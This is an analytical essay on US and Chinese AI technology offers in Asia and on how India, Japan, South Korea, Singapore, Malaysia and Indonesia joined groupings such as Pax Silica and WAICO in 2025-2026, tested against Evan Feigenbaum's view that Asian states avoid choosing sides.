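1. Offer growth, jobs and skills. Asian governments care most about these, and China already has something to offer. In *Is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation Performance Art or Meaningful Collaboration?* (Feigenbaum, 2026), he observed that Chinese investment in Central Asia had spread from oil, gas and mining to renewable energy and digital services. Chinese companies that once brought in their own workers were training local ones. He still questioned how much of the value stayed in the region, which suggests an opening for an American offer.
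2. Stop asking states to refuse Chinese money and technology outright. He thinks the demand will get little traction in "90% of the region", because most governments cannot afford to comply. Washington would do better to work with them on the terms under which China operates.
3. Take part in regional rule-making. Asian states have shown with the CPTPP, RCEP and DEPA that they will write rules without the United States, and American companies then have to live with the results.
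4. Build coalitions by function. Governments differ too much on data, trade and security to fit into one bloc, and a state that will cooperate on minerals may refuse on cloud services.
5. Separate the technologies that need security limits from those that do not. He puts China's share of the world's cancer cases at 26 or 27 percent and expects its laboratories to develop new treatments. If Washington treats all biotechnology as a threat, American patients may lose access to some of them.

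The last recommendation is the hardest to apply to AI. Feigenbaum concedes that fast computing can speed up medical research but also simulate a nuclear weapons test. He offers no rule for which AI chips Washington should sell to which countries, or which models it should share. He also does not say whether his tolerance of Chinese technology covers a ministry that puts Huawei chips in its data centre or only one that builds a chatbot on a Chinese model, although the risks are very different.

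Feigenbaum is also vague about funding and political support. An offer of growth and jobs would presumably require lower tariffs or more development finance, probably both. He insists that foreign policy rarely succeeds without support at home, but does not explain how a president could win that support for opening the American market to Asian exports.

### The case for an American AI stack

Critics have a serious reason to reject Feigenbaum's tolerance of Chinese technology. According to the essay on Japan in the collection introduced by Hass and colleagues, China is building its AI into the region's infrastructure and trying to make its standards the default. A new centre in Nanning, in southern China, promotes joint AI projects with Southeast Asian states in farming, health care and transport. The essay concludes that if the strategy works, control over standards will give Beijing lasting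 leverage.

A health ministry, for example, might train its staff on a Chinese system, format its records to suit it and commission software that runs on nothing else. Leaving would then cost more each year, and Beijing could threaten to withhold updates or repairs during a dispute. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will want Washington to press its partners towards an American stack now, before switching becomes too expensive.

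Feigenbaum's own work supports the premise. Beijing punished Lotte over a missile defence decision, and losing a national health system would do far more harm than losing 90 supermarkets.

He has not answered this objection as it applies to AI, so this reply is an inference from his other arguments. He would probably say that pressure will fail because governments that need cheap technology will buy it anyway. He could add that an American stack also makes countries dependent on a government that restricts what foreign companies may sell and reopens deals it has already made, as he said it did with South Korea and Canada. Washington also weakens its case if it tells partners to buy American while some of the president's advisers want to keep the best technology at home. He would instead have Washington offer good American products and agree with partners on conditions for every supplier,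 such as security inspections and a guaranteed right to move data elsewhere.

This reply is stronger for models than for hardware. A ministry can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run them on its own machines, and keep using them whatever the developer's government does. It would still need someone to improve the model and check it for hidden faults. Chips wear out and providers can switch off cloud services, so the choice of supplier matters much more for both, and joint conditions would offer little protection if the supplier's government decided to break them.

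### Could Washington and Beijing run Asia together?

All this advice assumes that Asian states will keep some freedom to choose. They would have much less if the United States and China settled the region's affairs between themselves, an arrangement American strategists in the late 2000s called a G2. Feigenbaum told Pacific Polarity, "There isn't going to be a G2 in Asia". Washington would have to bargain over its alliances and Taiwan, and Beijing over parts of its domestic system, and neither trusts the other enough to do so. Asia's larger states would also insist on a say, as the CPTPP had shown.

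Four months later Trump revived the term himself, before meeting Xi in South Korea. He seems to have meant something looser by it. John Lee, who wrote on Australia for Hass and colleagues, took it to mean that the two countries were the most powerful in the world. Ngeow Chow Bing, writing on Malaysia, found that Beijing had no interest in the formula but saw opportunities in it.

The United States and China had already worked side by side on a ceasefire between Thailand and Cambodia in July 2025. Trump used tariff negotiations to push the two countries into it, and its sponsors described it as "co-organised" by the United States with China's "active participation". Klaus Heinrich Raditio writes in the same collection that fighting resumed within a month.

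The summits of 2026 produced little joint management either, and the United States and China are in no position to run the region together when they cannot settle their own disputes over trade and technology. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi held their first three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin and issued a peace declaration that analysts called vague. AsiaOne reported that China's account of Xi's talks with Trump left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls. The truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and China had delivered only a fraction of the farm purchases it had promised beyond soybeans.

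Smaller states can still lose from a much narrower bargain. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump says historic summit with Xi, Putin already a 'win' before event* that the Shenzhen meeting unnerved countries that feared the great powers would disregard their interests. Xi used the meeting to press Trump on Taiwan, and Dan Wang of Eurasia Group thought China had already gained ground on both Taiwan and technology restrictions. Feigenbaum had warned in January 2025 that Trump might appease Beijing over Taiwan or use the island as a bargaining chip. In the interview he treated such worries as tactical, which looks too relaxed after a year of summits.

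Trump did try to reassure the region on the same trip. *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN* (See, 2026) described him praising Southeast Asian leaders in Manila two days before he met Xi. Some governments may not have needed the reassurance. Raditio expected a pause in the rivalry to let Indonesia deal with either power with less fear of offending the other.

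## How India, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia chose AI partners, 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 Indonesia helped found a Chinese-led AI organization, even though a recent trade agreement required it to consult Washington about some digital pacts. Choices like this one test Feigenbaum's claim that Asian states will not pick one side. He made that claim about trade, finance and technology broadly, and has written little about particular AI deals. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other people, some of whom favor different policies.

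### What Washington and Beijing offer

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI, and the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Companies form a consortium to assemble a "full-stack" package of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. American officials offer the approved packages to foreign buyers as what the Commerce Department calls a "menu". A chosen consortium can get faster decisions on export licences, but its package must leave out Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

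The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It picked 33 consortia in November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which American officials now often write instead of AI. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned that the programme might approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If so, the number of consortia is weak evidence that the programme has changed any Asian buyer's mind. Companies with something to sell also pay for research on these questions. Google, for example, sponsored John Lee's study for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

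Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of the American offer. Seven countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 signatories to a separate statement on expanding access to AI. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The founding declaration is not binding, and Bean, who favours the initiative, found few tangible results. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent.

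On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, including manufacturing know-how, ports and communications networks. They also called for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect these assets from "undue access, influence or control", and proposed five working groups. The declaration does not name China, but *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle".

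China competes mainly on price and openness. Its developers release many of their models with open weights. Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026), in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, write that Chinese models cost considerably less to use and that Chinese firms lead in applying AI to manufacturing and logistics. Huawei also sells the lower layers of the AI stack, including its own Ascend chips.

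China now offers other countries an AI organization as well as AI products. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement that set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Eight more soon followed, including Vietnam and Brunei on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO is supposed to train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the United Nations' work on AI. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that most members have limited technical capabilities. It leaves open whether they will shape WAICO's standards or simply adopt China's.

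### India

India was not among the founders of Pax Silica, and Indian commentators worried that it had missed a chance to shape semiconductor supply chains. In January 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said Washington would invite it. India signed on 20 February, the last day of the AI summit it was hosting. A tariff deal that same month partly repaired its relations with Trump.

*India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari 2026) explains what India stood to gain from signing. Bhandari works at Carnegie India, part of the same institution as Feigenbaum, but the analysis is Bhandari's own. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put India in a middle tier of countries that could buy advanced AI chips only under licence. Trump's administration withdrew that rule in May. The Pax Silica declaration went further and referred to giving trusted partners access to the "full stack" of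 AI technology.

India needs that access because computing power is its main bottleneck. The government offers developers cheap computing time, but the processors come from Nvidia and Google. American companies are also paying for much of the new capacity. In October 2025, Google announced a $15 billion investment in an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and two months later Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India.

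Chinese goods are still common in India's electronics supply chains, and Bhandari thinks that Indian firms building AI systems may prefer cheap Chinese hardware to the domestic equipment their government favours. American export controls have limited this trade indirectly, by leaving China so short of chips and chipmaking tools that its suppliers concentrate on demand at home. India contributes more in AI models and applications, which its companies have built, and in electrical equipment. Indian firms are among the world's ten largest suppliers of the backup power systems and switchgear that data centres use.

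Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. If India bars Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it will probably do so for its own reasons, as it did when it kept Huawei out of its telecoms networks. This fits Feigenbaum's description of governments that cooperate on one task and keep their distance on others. India's absence from WAICO, the Chinese-led AI body, fits it less well, since India had joined the Chinese-led infrastructure bank ten years earlier but this time signed both American-led declarations.

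### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which American chip designers need. This memory consists of stacks of chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Nvidia buys the memory and sells finished processors back to South Korea. In October 2025 it announced that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to the South Korean government and to companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

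The same Korean companies also manufacture in China. Samsung has a large memory plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix has one in Wuxi, and both plants need American equipment. In August 2025 Washington revoked the standing permission that let the two companies ship it there, and later gave them annual approval for 2026 instead. American rules have also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, even when a Korean company makes it in South Korea. Seoul therefore stays close to Washington on chips partly by choice and partly because Korean chipmakers need it to stay in business.

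Seoul has tried hardest to develop its own AI models. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build national models with state support. It dropped Naver's team in January 2026 after a dispute over a component taken from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The programme still depends on Nvidia's processors, so Seoul's idea of independence applies to the model, not the hardware.

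Japan is strongest further back in the supply chain. Its companies dominate the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits, and Tokyo Electron is one of the largest makers of chip equipment. In July 2023, following American controls on China, Tokyo restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The decision was expensive because China was one of the industry's biggest customers. Tokyo Electron still made roughly two-fifths of its sales there in the year to March 2025.

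Japanese developers have been more willing to use Chinese models. In 2025 ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company, released a Japanese-language model built on the Chinese model Qwen, with help from a government programme for domestic developers. Japan supported this work while restricting the sale of equipment to Chinese chip factories.

Japan and South Korea are the hardest cases for Feigenbaum. Both founded Pax Silica, both signed in San Francisco, and neither joined WAICO. But he never claimed that American allies were neutral. In his and Manning's terms, they belong to Security Asia, and chips have become part of security. Their choices count more clearly against his expectation that allies would have divided strategies, at least on chips.

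### Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia

Singapore combines the two powers' technology most openly. It helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. In November 2025 its national AI programme, AI Singapore, released a version of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, built on Qwen. Earlier versions used models from Google and Meta. Singapore also has little land or energy to spare, and Wong and colleagues describe how it used that scarcity to set demanding rules for data centres and became a reference point for the region.

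Malaysia has more freedom to choose and wants chips from both the United States and China. According to Wong and colleagues, a former trade minister said explicitly that neutrality included access to both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. Malaysia has much to lose from a quarrel with either power, because it does 13 percent of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, and electrical and electronic goods make up 44.3 percent of its exports.

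Malaysia's experience shows that neutrality can be difficult. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei's Ascend chips, then retracted the remarks within a day. The US Commerce Department had warned a week earlier that using these chips anywhere in the world might break American export controls. In July Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips, after Washington complained that some were reaching China through Southeast Asia. Malaysia nevertheless became a founding member of WAICO a year later.

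Indonesia took a similar course. At a cabinet meeting on 13 July 2026, President Prabowo Subianto ordered the government to join WAICO, according to ANTARA, the state news agency. Indonesia hoped to gain training, infrastructure and more influence over global AI rules. *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) cites analysts who said membership might strain the trade agreement with Washington and limit access to American models. The agreement's consultation clause covers digital trade pacts that could jeopardise American interests. Indonesia can argue that the clause does not apply because WAICO's aims are cooperation and training.

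The largest Indonesian project relies on American chips. A planned 360-megawatt campus on Batam island, near Singapore, is due to run 170,000 Nvidia processors from early 2027. Firmus Technologies, an Australian company, will operate it, and DayOne, based in Singapore, is helping to develop it. Indonesia supplies the land and power, but foreign customers may use much of the capacity. Indonesian companies have also built Sahabat-AI, a family of models for Indonesian and local languages, on a far smaller scale.

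Hosting American infrastructure can be unpopular. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The Philippines had joined Pax Silica but did not sign the San Francisco Declaration.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an emergency export control order to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Wong and colleagues, the order required the company to restrict two frontier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to US nationals. Washington later lifted it.

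Such an order can take effect much faster than a ban on chips. A data centre can keep running the processors it already has after new sales stop. But a closed model runs on servers that its developer controls or rents, and a hospital's software has to send a request to those servers each time it uses the model. If the developer refuses foreign requests, the software loses access at once.

The order also based access on American nationality. According to Wong and colleagues, a user in Tokyo would have lost access just as a user in Beijing would, although Japan was an ally and a founder of Pax Silica. Three months earlier, Bhandari had urged Washington to assure partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had already adopted. The order came close to the technonationalism that Feigenbaum had warned of in January 2025, though he was not writing about Anthropic.

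Washington issued a single order and later withdrew it, so the episode is stronger evidence of its power than of its usual behavior. Still, the possibility of another such order is enough to justify a second supplier for another country's health ministry. The obvious choice is an open-weight model run on the ministry's own machines, and many of the best ones are Chinese.

China may not be a reliable source of new models either. The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters report from August 2026, says that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models. A government that relies on a Chinese model might not get the next version, so the argument for hedging applies to both powers.

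### Illustration: a health ministry chooses layer by layer

A hypothetical health ministry in a Southeast Asian country wants an AI assistant to summarize patient records in the national language, and it faces the same constraints as real ministries.

The ministry begins with chips and chooses Nvidia's, which are easier to use because most AI software already supports them. They come with American conditions on who may use or resell them, and these conditions can change. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a rule of November 2026 increased scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centres abroad and required licences for five more countries. The ministry could buy Huawei's chips without an American licence, but the warning of May 2025 makes them a legal risk. Running both in one system would also force engineers to adapt and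 test the software twice.

The ministry next needs a building and a cloud service. It can buy generators from India and cooling equipment from China without affecting its choice of model. Renting a Chinese cloud that runs on Huawei chips would affect that choice, because the developers of closed American models decide where their models run, and the ministry could not install one there. It could send requests to an American server over the internet, but patient records would then leave the country, which local data rules might forbid. The ministry instead rents space from a local company and installs its own processors there.

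Mixing American and Chinese technology is easiest at the model layer. The ministry downloads a Chinese open-weight model, has local engineers train it further on the national language, and runs it on the Nvidia processors. It also pays for a closed American model for work that involves no patient data. Washington's full-stack packages exclude Chinese technology, so the ministry could not buy this combination as one of them. The Commerce Department also plans "on-demand" consortia, which need to cover only the layers a deal requires. The ministry might buy American hardware this way and add a Chinese model itself, if the contract allows it.

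Finally, a local company writes the application. The ministry asks it to store records in an open format and to make the model easy to replace. This costs a little more at the start, but a future minister can change models without retraining every nurse.

| Layer | The ministry's choice | Can it mix suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Hardly: American rules make Huawei's chips a legal risk |
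| Data centre and cloud | Local company, with equipment from several countries | Yes, but a Chinese cloud would rule out installing closed American models |
| Models | Chinese open-weight model, plus an American one for other work | Yes, outside a full-stack American package |
| Application | Local software company | Yes, if the ministry insists on open formats |

Chinese open-weight models can run on American chips, but closed American models can run on Chinese chips only if their developers agree. A government that wants to keep using both countries' technology therefore has a good reason to start with American hardware, even if it trusts neither power, so an American chip sale in Southeast Asia is poor evidence that the buyer has sided with Washington.

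### Joining one side and buying from both

Membership of the rival groupings looks much more like a choice of sides.

| Country | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore | Yes | Yes | No |
| Philippines | Yes | No | No |
| Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam | No | No | Yes |
| Thailand | No | No | No |

None of these countries belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Feigenbaum expected shifting coalitions with overlapping members, as in Asian trade, where Japan and Vietnam belong to both the CPTPP and RCEP. The AI groupings overlap far less. Malaysia and Indonesia stayed out of Pax Silica but helped to found WAICO, the Chinese body, so Wong and colleagues are only partly right that the two countries "stayed out of the fray".

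Governments' technology purchases still support Feigenbaum's view better than their memberships in Pax Silica and WAICO do. Singapore builds on a Chinese model, and Indonesia is preparing a site for 170,000 American processors. Membership has also required little of governments so far. Pax Silica is non-binding, and WAICO was still settling its leadership when its first members joined. Governments may have joined mainly to please a partner or take part in discussions.

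Washington may try to make it harder for these countries to work with both American and Chinese AI partners. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test" for members. By August his department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on AI access. In the draft, the department wrote, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and said that no country could combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The Jerusalem Post could not say when Washington would send the letter, or whether it would change the text first.

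The draft is close to the kind of demand that Feigenbaum thinks most of the region will refuse. It would be a fairly weak test of his view in Southeast Asia, because Kazakhstan was the only country then known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Indonesia and Malaysia are outside Pax Silica, so they have no membership to lose. If Washington made access to Nvidia's processors conditional on leaving WAICO, that would be a much harder test, because Batam's data centre cannot open without them.
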